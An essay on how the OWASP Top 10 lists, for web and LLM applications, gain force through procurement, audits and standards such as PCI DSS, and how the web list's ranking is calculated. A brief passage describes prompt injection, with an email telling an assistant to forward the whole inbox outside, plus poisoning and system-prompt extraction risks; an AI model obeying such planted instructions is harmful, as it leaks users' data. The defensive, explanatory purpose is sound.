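# Ranked top-ten risk lists as a governance instrument for AI application security

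## What is a ranked top-ten risk list, and how can it govern anything?

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is a ranked list of ten security risks in software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text in response to input. Such software includes customer service chatbots, coding assistants and tools that summarise contracts. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation for software security. Its GenAI Security Project published the current edition, the third since 2023, on August 3, 2026. *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026) explains each risk and gives sample attacks and countermeasures for readers ranging from developers to heads of security. The ranking comes mostly from a vote among practitioners, with a smaller correction from records of past incidents. People downloaded the list more than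 10,000 times within 48 hours, according to OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026).

Nobody has to follow the list, because OWASP cannot fine, license or inspect anyone. OWASP began in December 2001 and became an American non-profit corporation in 2004. Volunteers create and maintain its projects, more than 275 by its own count, including software tools, training material and technical standards, all free of charge. The GenAI Security Project is part of OWASP and has corporate sponsors such as F5 and WitnessAI and some 30,000 members on LinkedIn. OWASP's best-known publication, the Web Top 10, is much older. It is a ranked list of ten web application risks and dates from 2003.

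### Weakness, vulnerability, incident, risk

Security writing keeps apart four words that ordinary speech runs together. One online shop can illustrate them all.

Suppose the shop's programmers paste whatever a customer types into the search box into a query, a command for the shop's database. A visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of a product name can then run their own commands on the database. The *CWE Glossary*, published by the American non-profit MITRE, describes a failure in which the code reads the input, checks it badly for dangerous characters, inserts it into a query and sends the query to the database, which runs it. Building queries in this way is a weakness, a type of mistake that can turn up in any product. MITRE's public catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), lists this one as CWE-89, SQL injection.

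A vulnerability is that mistake in a particular product. If version 3 of a shop package has the careless search box and an attacker can exploit it, version 3 has a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw "resulting from a weakness" that an attacker can use to damage a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE Program gives each known vulnerability its own identifier and public record, so that the vendor, the researcher who found it and the customers know they are discussing the same flaw.

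If somebody uses the search box to copy the shop's customer list, that is an incident. Many vulnerabilities never lead to one, but writers on AI security use "incident" more loosely. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compare the LLM list, which they help to lead, with 6,639 labelled "incidents". Of these, 6,297 come from public vulnerability databases, which can record a flaw in a product before it has harmed anyone.

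Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be for a particular person or organisation. A shop that stores no customer data can run a faulty package at much lower risk than one that does. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each vulnerability a severity score, which people often mistake for a measure of risk. The security company Rapid7 (2023) explained in an account of the system's fourth version that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Vendors and researchers can supply the base score, but only the organisation that runs the software can supply the facts about its own situation. A list that addresses every organisation at once cannot include those facts.

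### The two current lists

The Web Top 10 order below follows the eighth edition, OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). The LLM order follows SC Media's report on the release of the 2026 edition.

| Rank | Web Top 10 (2025) | LLM Top 10 (2026) | The LLM entry in plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broken Access Control | Prompt Injection | Input makes the model act against the developer's instructions. |
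| 2 | Security Misconfiguration | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Confidential data gets out through a channel nobody authorised. |
| 3 | Software Supply Chain Failures | Excessive Agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. |
| 4 | Cryptographic Failures | Supply Chain | A model, dataset or add-on from outside arrives with tampering in it. |
| 5 | Injection | Data and Model Poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model to change its behaviour. |
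| 6 | Insecure Design | Unbounded Consumption | Attackers can run up computing costs or exhaust the service. |
| 7 | Authentication Failures | Misinformation | Wrong output looks credible enough for a person or program to act on it. |
| 8 | Software or Data Integrity Failures | Hidden Context Exposure | Outsiders extract instructions or settings that the application gives the model out of users' sight. |
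| 9 | Security Logging & Alerting Failures | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that picks documents for the model. |
| 10 | Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions | Improper Output Handling | The application passes the model's output to other software without checking it. |

Broken access control, the top entry on the web list, means that an application lets users do things they aren't allowed to do. For example, a customer might change a number in a web address and see a stranger's invoice. Prompt injection is less familiar. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email, and one message tells it to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the assistant obeys, the sender has injected a prompt without touching the application's code.

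Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the same fix does not work. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the customer's text separately so that it cannot confuse them. Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for LLM applications, explains that a model has no such separation because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents in one stream. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed and to limit what the model can do when that happens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

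That advice explains much of the concern with excessive agency. The email assistant needs to read a mailbox, but if its connection to the mail system also lets it send, the planted line can do far more damage than if it can only read. The potential harm is greater with agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps. OWASP has had a separate top ten for agents since December 2025, which the security vendor Tenable (2025) described on its release. The LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers it as an actor. OWASP first made this distinction in the 2026 edition, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

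Although OWASP calls the entries on both lists risks, the web entries are groups of weaknesses. Broken Access Control, the top entry, covers 40 of the weakness types in MITRE's CWE dictionary, and the ten entries together cover 248 of its 968. MITRE's page for the top entry, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025*, prohibits using it to label a real vulnerability because it is a category, not a weakness. The LLM entries are more mixed. Prompt injection is a method of attack, improper output handling is a programming mistake, and misinformation is a bad result. Some incidents could fit under several of them. OWASP acknowledges the same problem with its web list, saying it was "basically impossible to create ten categories without some level of overlap".

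### What the ranking adds

A catalogue of 968 weaknesses helps people name a problem but doesn't help them decide what to fix first. A top-ten list adds a cut-off and a ranking.

Lambros and Wilson describe how the working group considered twenty candidate entries for the 2026 edition, merged four into broader entries and left six off the list. Nothing about LLM applications makes ten the right cut-off, but the eleventh risk gets no entry, number or page of countermeasures, even if the tenth is hardly more pressing.

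A team with money for three projects can use the order to decide which three to consider first, but the order looks more exact than it is. Lambros and Wilson recalculated the ranking 16,000 times, each time drawing different plausible values for the vote and the incident rates. Prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure came out on top almost every time. Excessive agency, supply chain, and data and model poisoning formed a middle group, with unbounded consumption behind them. Lambros and Wilson could not put the last four entries in any order. The published list still numbers those four seven to ten, and a reader cannot tell from the page that the difference between second and third is meaningful while the difference between eighth and ninth may not be.

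People also use a risk's rank as its name. They write "LLM06" in test plans and questionnaires, but LLM06 was excessive agency in the 2025 edition and is unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. Respan's practical complaint about the reshuffle is that a document citing the number without the year now refers to a different risk.

### How a voluntary text gains force

OWASP cannot compel anyone, so any force its lists have comes from people who choose to act on them. People can act on a list in four ways, and the consequences of ignoring it differ in each.

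The mildest way a ranked list governs is by directing attention. According to Lambros and Wilson, organisations use the LLM list to decide which risks get a control, a test case or a line in an audit. Others pass such lists on. When the 2025 web edition appeared, the Thai computer emergency team published a notice, ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025), which highlighted the rise of supply chain failures to third place. A training course that follows the ten headings likewise directs its students to those ten risks. Nobody checks the result or penalises anyone for ignoring the list. The order of the risks matters most in this form of governance, because people run out of time and budget as they work down the list.

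Buyers can do more with a list because they can make it a condition of purchase. A company that buys software usually cannot see how well the seller built it, so it asks questions, and a well-known list supplies them. Reflectiz's *OWASP Top Ten 2025*, a web security vendor's guide, describes the web list as an influence on vendor questionnaires and procurement. Once the buyer writes the list into a tender or contract, an otherwise optional text becomes an obligation between the two parties. A seller who cannot claim to meet it may lose the sale, and one who claims so falsely may be in breach. The ranking tends to lose its effect in the process. A clause that demands protection against "the OWASP Top 10" makes the first and tenth entries equally binding and does not cover an unlisted eleventh risk.

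Auditors and penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to attack it, must settle what to examine before they start, and the client wants to know what it is paying for. A top-ten list gives them a scope that both sides recognise. It also shapes the report. Respan's testing product, for instance, attaches OWASP identifiers to each finding so that a reviewer can see which risk it falls under. But if the tester checks only the ten listed risks and finds nothing, the client may wrongly conclude that the system is secure.

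Finally, a regulator or standards body can cite the list. Everyone subject to the rule then has to deal with the list, whatever they think of its merits. The usual example for the web list is PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Unless the rule specifies an edition, OWASP's volunteers can change what it requires by revising their own document. The 2026 LLM edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. The mapping lets a compliance department treat the list as part of work it already does, but it doesn't oblige anyone to use the list, because OWASP is the one citing NIST.

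### Awareness document and verification standard

How well a list serves these purposes depends on what kind of text it is. An awareness document draws attention to risks without setting requirements, while a verification standard consists of requirements that a tester can check an application against. OWASP's web list is an awareness document, and its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) is a verification standard. Buyers also put the ASVS into tenders and contracts to set a minimum level of security, according to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*.

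Software can only partly check the logging entry on OWASP's web list. It can detect that an application keeps no log of security events, but OWASP says that finding out whether anybody reads the log and reacts in time takes interviews and a sample of past responses. Insecure design, another entry on the web list, is beyond most forms of testing. OWASP therefore recommends the list for awareness and entry-level training, rates it a bare minimum as a coding standard or a basis for penetration tests, and tells makers of security tools to use only ASVS. It discourages claims that a tool covers the whole Top 10 because such a claim is "simply untrue".

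Andrew van der Stock, a long-time leader of the web list, says he put a warning at the front of the 2007 edition that it was not a standard, but people adopted it as one anyway. He told Pivot Point Security (2020) that this happened because the list is so approachable, and readers see ten things and think, "That's all I need to do." OWASP's own position has varied. OWASP (2017) accepted that the list had become "the de facto application security standard" and worded that year's entries in a testable way to help organisations adopt it. On its current page for the list, OWASP first calls it "the reference standard" for web risks and, two paragraphs later, an awareness document, so a purchasing manager could quote either description.

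The LLM Top 10 has the same form as the web list, with explanations and advice instead of the requirements found in a verification standard, and buyers, auditors and rule-makers can adopt it by the same four routes. The web list has been used this way for more than twenty years. The first question is what effect that use has had on the security of web applications and on the habits of the people who build and check them. The second is whether the LLM list, after three years and three editions, is having the same effect.

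## How did the web list become a compliance requirement?

OWASP published its first list of ten web application flaws in 2003 to help government agencies and companies decide which to deal with first. InternetNews' *Open Source Group Issues Top Ten Web Vulnerabilities* reported OWASP's warning that the flaws were "surprisingly common" and that unsophisticated attackers could exploit them with easily available tools. Firewalls did little to stop the attacks, because they arrived inside legitimate requests to a website.

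On December 12, 2003, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, endorsed the list. J. Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told an industry committee that companies overwhelmed by new vulnerabilities could turn to lists such as OWASP's. He said that if every company eliminated the ten flaws, "their work wouldn't be done", but they would be significantly safer.

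OWASP printed his remarks on a page of endorsements, and several of the other endorsers already treated the list as a benchmark. Steven Christey of MITRE wrote that customers could use it to ask vendors for a minimum level of security and to identify those who fell short. Lisa Gallagher of URAC, an American healthcare accreditor, warned that healthcare organisations whose applications contained the flaws might have difficulty complying with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Jeff Williams, who led the Top 10 project, was among the first to suggest using the list as a standard. He urged companies to adopt it immediately as "a minimum standard for web application security", though OWASP later told readers not to use it as a standard.

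Organizations soon adopted the list. OWASP's *Top 10 2004* (2004) names 26 users, among them British Telecom, IBM Global Services and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms. According to OWASP, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) had listed the Top 10 among the key practices for certifying the US military's IT systems, and the payment card industry had "adopted" it. OWASP also wrote that the FTC "strongly recommends" the list to all companies, a stronger endorsement than Beales gave in his speech.

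### Eight editions

The table follows OWASP's editions and, for the two latest, *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a history by the security testing company NVISO. Among the flaws it lists, cross-site scripting lets an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a bank transfer.

| Edition | A main change | How OWASP presented the list |
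|---|---|---|
| 2003 | First list | The ten most critical flaws |
| 2004 | Minor update | An awareness document for every company to adopt |
| 2007 | Cross-site request forgery joins the list | "an education piece, not a standard" |
| 2010 | OWASP ranks by risk, not frequency alone | "not an application security program" |
| 2013 | Components with known vulnerabilities get their own entry | A way to raise awareness and get started |
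| 2017 | Insufficient logging joins after a survey of practitioners | "the de facto application security standard" |
| 2021 | Insecure design joins; cross-site scripting merges into injection | An awareness document and, as a standard, a "bare minimum" |
| 2025 | Mishandling of exceptional conditions joins | Primarily an awareness document |

In the 2007 edition, OWASP asked readers not to adopt the document as a policy or standard "without talking to us first", but compliance was already influencing the list's contents. OWASP took most of the ranking from MITRE's counts of reported vulnerabilities. It placed cryptographic mistakes eighth and ninth even though the counts did not put them there, partly because they caused compliance problems under version 1.1 of PCI DSS, the payment card standard. The card industry was itself drawing on OWASP's list at the time.

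Each official citation of the OWASP Top 10 made the next one easier. In the 2013 edition, OWASP pointed to citations by MITRE, PCI DSS, DISA and the FTC as evidence of the list's standing. In 2017, after a dispute over the first draft, OWASP accepted the label of de facto standard. It recommended ASVS, its verification standard, to large and high-performing organisations "if a true standard is required", and called the Top 10 a great start for most others. A security manager could reasonably take that as permission to use the Top 10 as a standard.

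Meanwhile, the entries were becoming less suitable as compliance requirements. NVISO counts twelve categories added over the list's history and only seven removed, none since 2017. OWASP has made room for new categories by merging old ones, so injection now includes cross-site scripting, and broken access control includes several flaws that were once separate entries. Half of the current categories cover more than thirty weakness types each. A reviewer in 2007 could search an application for cross-site scripting and report the result, but "Insecure Design" is much less specific about what to look for.

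### How the list entered the payment card standard

The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body, writes PCI DSS, which applies to organisations that store, process or transmit payment card data. The card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle merchants' card payments) decide who must comply and who must prove it. A shop must therefore comply with PCI DSS to take cards, whether or not the law requires it.

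PCI DSS addresses the Top 10 in requirement 6.5, on secure software development. SC Magazine's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* describes the original version as a clear instruction to test web applications for OWASP's ten vulnerabilities. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten (2004)* describes the 2004 list as "required for compliance with PCI DSS version 1.1". Others read the wording more loosely. When a participant in a 2005 mailing-list debate objected that OWASP had no power to require anything, OWASP's founder, Mark Curphey, pointed him to section 6.5. Curphey conceded that the obligation might only be implied, but argued that "without any credible alternatives, implication is really a requirement".

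The web list probably became a compliance requirement because the payment card industry needed something to cite, and in 2005 little else was short, free and widely known.

Curphey had earlier praised the list as a place to start, but in *OWASP Top Ten* (2005) he called for a rewrite because companies were using it for jobs it could not do. They used it to evaluate products, compare security programmes and assess applications, though its entries were a mixture of attacks, vulnerabilities and protective mechanisms. He had recently examined a site that had passed a Top 10 test but that an attacker could still have taken over completely. He thought PCI's adoption of the list was dangerous because companies would use a pass as an excuse after a breach. He proposed six separate lists, including one of root causes and one of things to look for in an assessment tool.

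MasterCard's experience suggests he was right about the testing problem. According to SC Magazine, in July 2005 the company told the vendors who scanned merchants' systems for PCI purposes to test for the whole Top 10. On March 23, 2006 it cut this to two flaws, cross-site scripting and SQL injection. MasterCard explained that vendors couldn't consistently detect the rest with safe, passive scans and often needed intrusive tests to find them. SC Magazine accused it of lowering the bar instead of demanding better vendors. But part of the problem was the list itself, because an outside scan can't establish whether an application stores its data securely. In December 2005, a volunteer posting as mike.owasp (2005), in *New OWASP project*, had announced an attempt to write minimum requirements for sites that handle card data, arguing that the Top 10 was neither comprehensive nor testable as a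 pass or fail.

### From requirement 6.5 to requirement 6.2.4

Two later versions of the PCI Security Standards Council's standard show how the connection loosened. They are version 3.2, *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2016), and version 4.0.1, *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024).

| | Version 3.2, requirement 6.5 | Version 4.0.1, requirement 6.2.4 |
|---|---|---|
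| Weaknesses or attacks named | Injection; buffer overflows; insecure cryptographic storage; insecure communications; improper error handling; cross-site scripting; improper access control; cross-site request forgery; broken authentication and session management; anything the company itself rates "high risk" | Injection; attacks on data and data structures; attacks on cryptography; attacks on business logic, including cross-site scripting and request forgery; attacks on access control; anything the company itself rates "high-risk" |
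| Mention of OWASP | The "OWASP Guide", one of three examples in a note | None |
| What the assessor checks | Policies, procedures and training records, plus interviews about each numbered item | Documented procedures, plus interviews with developers |

Requirement 6.5 of version 3.2 plainly derives from the Top 10, though it does not cite the list. It includes nine of the ten entries in OWASP's 2007 edition, two of them combined under access control, and omits only malicious file execution. The Council also reused OWASP's explanations. Its definition of a direct object reference, the flaw that lets a customer see a stranger's invoice by changing a number in a web address, matches OWASP's 2007 definition word for word.

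By April 2016, however, the 2007 edition was nearly nine years old, and OWASP had replaced it twice. The 2013 edition had separate entries for misconfiguration, components with known vulnerabilities, and redirects that send visitors to an attacker's site. The numbered items in 6.5 include none of these, although the Council covered default settings and software updates in other requirements. OWASP dropped cross-site request forgery in 2017 because testers had found it in only 5% of applications, but the Council's numbered list still included it.

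The Council had tried to prevent this kind of ageing. A note to 6.5 required companies to follow current industry best practices as these were updated. Its examples were the OWASP Guide, the SANS CWE Top 25 (a list of dangerous software errors) and the CERT secure coding rules. Mullin (2011) quotes the same examples in *PCI Compliance*, so the wording was at least five years old by 2016. The Guide is a much longer OWASP manual than the Top 10, and it covered more than 300 issues by OWASP's count in 2007. Read strictly, the note made OWASP's work an example of good practice and left companies to keep up with it, but the ten numbered items were the part that an assessor could tick off.

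An assessor checking the injection item under version 3.2 read the company's development policies and interviewed staff to confirm that programmers validated input and used parameterised queries. This check did not involve attacking the application or reading its code. Testing came under requirement 6.6, which gave companies with public web applications two options. They could have specialists review the application for every vulnerability in 6.5, at least once a year and after any changes, and correct what they found. Or they could install an automated filter, such as a web application firewall, to check incoming traffic for attacks. A company that chose the filter could satisfy 6.6 without anyone testing its code for the ten items.

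In version 4.0.1 the Council dropped the ten numbered items and organised the requirement around kinds of attack, so PCI DSS no longer requires the Top 10. Injection still comes first, and the list still includes access control and cryptography. But the Council files cross-site scripting under business logic, whereas OWASP had moved it into injection in 2021. The new requirement omits insecure design, and other parts of the standard cover logging, configuration and outside components. In nearby guidance, the Council recommends OWASP's Code Review Guide and mentions its method for rating risks.

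The newer requirement is somewhat broader than the old one because companies must address common attacks "including but not limited to" those named, but assessors check it in much the same way. The filter rule changed more in practice. Since March 31, 2025, companies with public web applications have had to run an automated filter and can no longer substitute the annual review.

It is harder to establish how far assessors ever went beyond the named items. *Beyond the OWASP top10* (2011), a talk by the security consultancy MDSec, listed "We did the OWASP Top 10, and the PCI Auditor went away" among its tempting "easy wins". The line is a joke on a slide, so it can't show how common the practice was, but the speaker evidently expected security people to recognise it.

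### Regulators and public bodies

Outside the card industry, officials have mostly cited the web list as advice. The FTC's *Security Check*, a guide for businesses, describes OWASP's list alongside another body's list of the twenty most exploited flaws in Windows and UNIX systems. Cooley's *FTC Releases New Data Security Guide*, a law firm's alert, dates a later and more consequential guide, *Start with Security*, to June 30, 2015 and says the FTC drew its ten lessons from more than fifty data security cases. In the seventh lesson, on product development, FTC staff endorsed testing for SQL injection and other common vulnerabilities OWASP had identified, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Releases Start with Security Guide to Practical Lessons from Data Security*. The same lesson is in the FTC's *Start with Security* (2023).

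Cooley advised clients that following the guide's lessons could help them avoid an FTC investigation, although the guide isn't a regulation and a company doesn't break the law by ignoring a named OWASP entry. If FTC staff have said publicly that these flaws are well known and easy to test for, a company that never tested for them will find it harder to argue that its security was adequate, because the list serves as evidence of what a competent company should have known.

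*Securing Web Application*, on the Hong Kong government's InfoSec site, advises developers to know OWASP's ten flaws and to write programming standards that avoid them, but does not require it. San José State University's *Standard Web Application Development* brings the subject into an internal rule, with a heading on learning the Top 10 directly below an instruction that developers "shall study and learn" the CWE/SANS Top 25. In New Zealand, *Web Application Development*, part of the government security manual from the signals intelligence agency GCSB, says public bodies "SHOULD" follow OWASP's guide to building secure web applications. That guide is again the long manual, so an official citation of OWASP does not always refer to the Top 10.

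In 2007 OWASP pointed software producers and their customers to its separate Secure Software Contract Annex, and told executives to put security requirements into purchasing policies. It didn't offer the Top 10 as contract wording, so buyers who wrote "OWASP Top 10" into a tender were taking a shortcut.

The clearest example of a voluntary list gaining legal weight is another body's list, the Critical Security Controls, a set of twenty safeguards from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. California law requires businesses that hold residents' personal information to maintain reasonable security but does not define "reasonable". In February 2016 the state's attorney general, Kamala Harris, published a report on four years of data breaches in which she treated the controls as the minimum for any organisation that collects or keeps personal information. In her view, an organisation that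 failed to implement all the controls relevant to its systems lacked reasonable security.

A judge could have disagreed with Harris's report, which was neither a statute nor a court ruling. But the attorney general enforces the state's privacy laws, so companies had good reason to take her reading of "reasonable" seriously. That reading turned a voluntary list into a test of legal duty, though the list's text had not changed.

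The Top 10 would be harder to use in this way. The Center's controls are things an organisation does, such as keeping an inventory of the devices on its network, which it can produce as evidence. OWASP's entries are things that can go wrong, and although a company can show that it took precautions against insecure design, it would struggle to prove that its software has no insecure design.

### What OWASP recommends instead

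OWASP's advice was firmer by the 2021 edition, which compares the Top 10 with ASVS across eleven possible uses. OWASP rates the Top 10 a "bare minimum" for coding standards, code review, peer review checklists, penetration tests and tool support, and useful only "occasionally" for design, unit testing, integration testing and supply chain security. ASVS gets a plain yes for all nine of these uses.

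The rating for tool support is hard to reconcile with OWASP's objection to vendors who claim full coverage of the Top 10, and the objection is better founded. Curphey explained the problem in 2005 using insecure storage, then one of the ten entries. A scanner that spots an unencrypted account number in a cookie, a small file that a website leaves in the browser, does find insecure storage, but it could miss an application that encrypts its data with a predictable key. The vendor's claim to "find insecure storage" would be accurate, but the customer would learn very little from it.

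In the 2007 edition of its list, OWASP promised its own standards, and the following year it published a beta version of the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS; OWASP, 2008). ASVS grouped requirements by subject, including logging, data protection and secure communication, and specified what a report of the results should contain.

Requirement 5.5 in an older edition, which OWASP has published with annotations, shows the difference in kind. It requires an application to perform and enforce input validation or encoding on the server side. In the online shop with the careless search box, the web page might refuse dangerous characters before the visitor can submit them. But that check runs in the visitor's browser, and an attacker can bypass the page and send the request directly. A tester does the same, using input that the page would have refused. If the server accepts it unchecked,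 the shop fails the requirement, and the programmers know they have to move the check to the server.

The Top 10's Injection entry covers that mistake along with dozens of others. In the same chapter of ASVS, SQL injection and attacks on directory lookups and operating system commands each have their own requirement, so an application can pass one and fail the next. No application can pass "Injection" as a whole, because a tester can only report having looked for it and found nothing, and the value of that report depends on how thoroughly the tester looked.

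NVISO considers three of the ten current web entries (broken access control, injection and authentication failures) highly relevant to an ordinary penetration test. It therefore sees it as a mistake for clients to request, or testers to sell, a test "according to the Top 10", and bases its own application assessments on ASVS.

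## How is the order of the web list worked out?

Companies were using the Top 10 as a benchmark within a year of its first edition, although that edition had little evidence behind it. Jeff Williams, who created the list, later called it "just anecdotal" in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10* (2017), a post on the site of Contrast Security, the security company he co-founded. For the 2025 edition, OWASP filled eight of the ten places using test results from more than 2.8 million applications and the other two using a survey of about 220 practitioners.

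### What the contributors send

OWASP asks security vendors, consultancies and other organisations for test results they already have, and does no testing of its own for the list. In its plan for the 2025 edition, OWASP asked only for the testing period, the number of applications tested and, for each weakness type, the number of applications that contained it. Contributors could add details such as programming language, region, industry, and whether people or tools had done most of the testing. The results had to date from 2021 or later.

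Twelve named organisations and several anonymous ones contributed data. They included Veracode, Sonar and Semgrep, which sell tools for finding flaws in code. The sample therefore consists of applications that somebody chose to test, and we can probably infer little from it about untested applications.

For the 2017 edition, OWASP told contributors to report on about 30 types of weakness, so no other type could appear in the results, however common it was. It removed the restriction for 2021, when contributors reported almost 400 types, and in 2025 they reported 589. The project leaders spent several months sorting these and ended with 248 types in ten categories, with at most 40 types in each. At least 341 of the reported types are therefore outside the list.

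OWASP considered a simpler design for 2021, with one weakness type per place. In the list this would have produced, which OWASP (2025) published, "reachable assertion" came first and division by zero second. A reachable assertion is a check in the code that an attacker can trigger to crash the program. "Known Vulns" appeared twice. The list would have been a poor basis for a training course. Some weakness types also don't exist in every programming language, and testers often file the same flaw under different types.

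Grouping solves these problems but requires judgement. The project leaders try to group weaknesses by cause instead of by symptom. Brian Glas, who runs the data analysis, compares a cause to a broken bone and a symptom to a sore arm. Where the leaders draw the boundaries affects the ranking. In 2025 they moved server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, from its own entry into broken access control, so its results now count towards that category, which ranks first.

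### Frequency and incidence

The project leaders also have to decide what to count. Suppose testers examine 1,000 applications. In 200 of them, a single error page reveals the server software's version. In each of another 20, a scanner finds 500 places where SQL injection is possible.

| Invented example | Revealing error page | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| Applications affected | 200 | 20 |
| Findings in each application | 1 | 500 |
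| Frequency (total findings) | 200 | 10,000 |
| Incidence rate (share of the 1,000 applications) | 20% | 2% |
| Severity out of 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Incidence rate × severity | 10 | 19 |

By frequency, SQL injection leads by fifty to one. By incidence rate, the error page leads by ten to one.

OWASP uses incidence, so an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as an application with four. It does this because a human tester usually reports a repeated flaw once, while a scanner reports every instance. If people had tested the 20 applications in the example, they might have recorded 20 findings instead of 10,000 for the same software. The team that finished the 2017 edition also said, in an article published by Contrast Security, that counting findings can exaggerate the risk of weaknesses that are easy to test for.

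The incidence rate counts an application with 500 injectable queries the same as an application with one, even though the first takes longer to repair and gives an attacker many more ways in.

Severity can reverse the order again. In the table, SQL injection overtakes the error page once each rate is multiplied by a severity score. Its severity score is nineteen times the error page's, and it would have stayed behind if the difference were under tenfold. OWASP's real scores are much closer together. Across its top four categories, the average exploit score, which measures how easy an attack is, ranges only from 7.04 to 8.17, and the average impact score from 3.84 to 5.23. If OWASP multiplies in this way, severity can change the order only of categories with similar rates.

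### Where the severity scores come from

For the 2017 edition, four project leaders used their own experience to rate how easy each weakness was to exploit and detect, and how much technical damage it could do. For 2021 they wanted ratings that depended less on their opinions, so they took ease of exploitation and technical damage from CVSS scores. They dropped detectability because they had no data for it.

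The 2025 method is similar. OWASP extracted CVE records from Dependency-Check, its tool for finding vulnerable components, and grouped them by weakness type. About 175,000 records had a weakness type. OWASP averaged the exploit and impact scores for each type and applied the averages to the matching weaknesses in the test results. It had to blend two versions of CVSS, because version 3 gives impact scores almost a point and a half higher on average than version 2. It left out version 4, which no longer provides the two scores in a convenient form.

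The calculation takes incidence and severity from different software. Incidence comes from the applications that contributors tested, many of them presumably built for a single company, while severity comes from flaws in products with public CVE records. OWASP therefore has to assume that a missing access check in a company's own ordering system is about as serious as the average missing access check in published software.

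### Is there a published formula?

OWASP calls the exploit and impact scores "the other half of the risk equation", but its description of the method does not give the equation. For the 2021 edition, the project leaders agreed to use the "high watermark", the highest incidence rate in each category, to "help set the order", but they did not explain what else determined it.

The score tables for the 2025 edition make it possible to test some simple guesses. These are the figures OWASP gives for the top four categories:

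| Published rank | Highest incidence rate | Average incidence rate | Exploit score | Impact score | Occurrences | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Broken Access Control | 20.15% | 3.74% | 7.04 | 3.84 | 1,839,701 | 32,654 |
| 2. Security Misconfiguration | 27.70% | 3.00% | 7.96 | 3.97 | 719,084 | 1,375 |
| 3. Software Supply Chain Failures | 9.56% | 5.72% | 8.17 | 5.23 | 215,248 | 11 |
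| 4. Cryptographic Failures | 13.77% | 3.80% | 7.23 | 3.90 | 1,665,348 | 2,185 |

No single column gives the published order. Broken access control, which the list ranks first, has the lowest exploit and impact scores of the four. Multiplying the average incidence rate by the sum of the exploit and impact scores puts supply chain failures first and misconfiguration last. Using the highest incidence rate instead gives the order misconfiguration, access control, cryptographic failures and supply chain failures. If the survey moved supply chain failures up, this second order is the closest to the published list, but it still swaps the top two. These figures don't show whether the project leaders used another factor or simply made a decision.

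Some of the percentages are also easy to misread. OWASP writes that on average 3.73% of tested applications had one or more of the 40 weakness types in broken access control, while a blogger's digest of OWASP's category pages gives the share as 100%. The 3.73% is probably an average of 40 separate rates, since one weakness type in the category reaches 20.15% alone. The 100% matches the category's maximum test coverage, the share of applications that testers checked for a given weakness. For the 2021 edition, OWASP wrote that 94% of applications "were tested for" some form of broken access control. A vendor who tells customers that every application has the problem may therefore be quoting the share of applications tested for it.

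### Why two places go to a survey

The project leaders describe their method as "data-informed, but not blindly data-driven" because test results lag behind attacks. Researchers first have to discover a new kind of flaw and work out how to test for it. Toolmakers then have to build the test into their products, which OWASP estimates takes anywhere from weeks to years, and run it on a large number of applications.

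Access flaws, the top category on the list, are probably undercounted because they are hard to test for fully. Williams estimated that a typical web application has a hundred endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests, and might have twenty kinds of user, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. A complete access test would have to try up to 2,000 combinations of endpoint and user. Most people, he said, scan as one ordinary user and perhaps as an administrator.

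OWASP asks practitioners which important risks the data might be missing. It ran the 2025 survey through a public Google form, so the respondents were people who follow OWASP closely enough to see the link and chose to answer. Longform.social reports 221 respondents. Fortuna, in *OWASP's Biggest Signal in Years*, counts 225 people surveyed and 212 who responded on supply chain failures. Of those 212, 106 ranked it first, which matches OWASP's statement that exactly half did.

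It is less clear which two places the survey filled, because sources name three candidates. OWASP writes that practitioners again voted logging and alerting failures onto the list. Fluid Attacks, a security testing company, names logging and supply chain failures as the two. But according to longform.social, Glas credited the survey with getting mishandling of exceptional conditions onto the list, while SecurityBrief US quotes him as crediting both the data and the survey.

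The 2021 edition suggests an explanation. Survey respondents that year ranked server-side request forgery first, outdated components second and logging third. Outdated components had already qualified on the test data, so the two places reserved for survey choices went to the first and third. If supply chain failures also qualified on the data in 2025, the reserved places would have been free for logging and exceptional conditions.

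### Supply chain failures

Software Supply Chain Failures ranks third on the list, although it has the fewest occurrences in the data. OWASP attributes the low number to the difficulty of testing, which is plausible. On average, testers checked only 27% of applications for the weaknesses in this category, compared with 43% for broken access control. Where they checked, they found these weaknesses more often than those of any other category. The average rate is 5.19% in the text of the entry and 5.72% in the score table, and a proposed correction would change the text to match the table.

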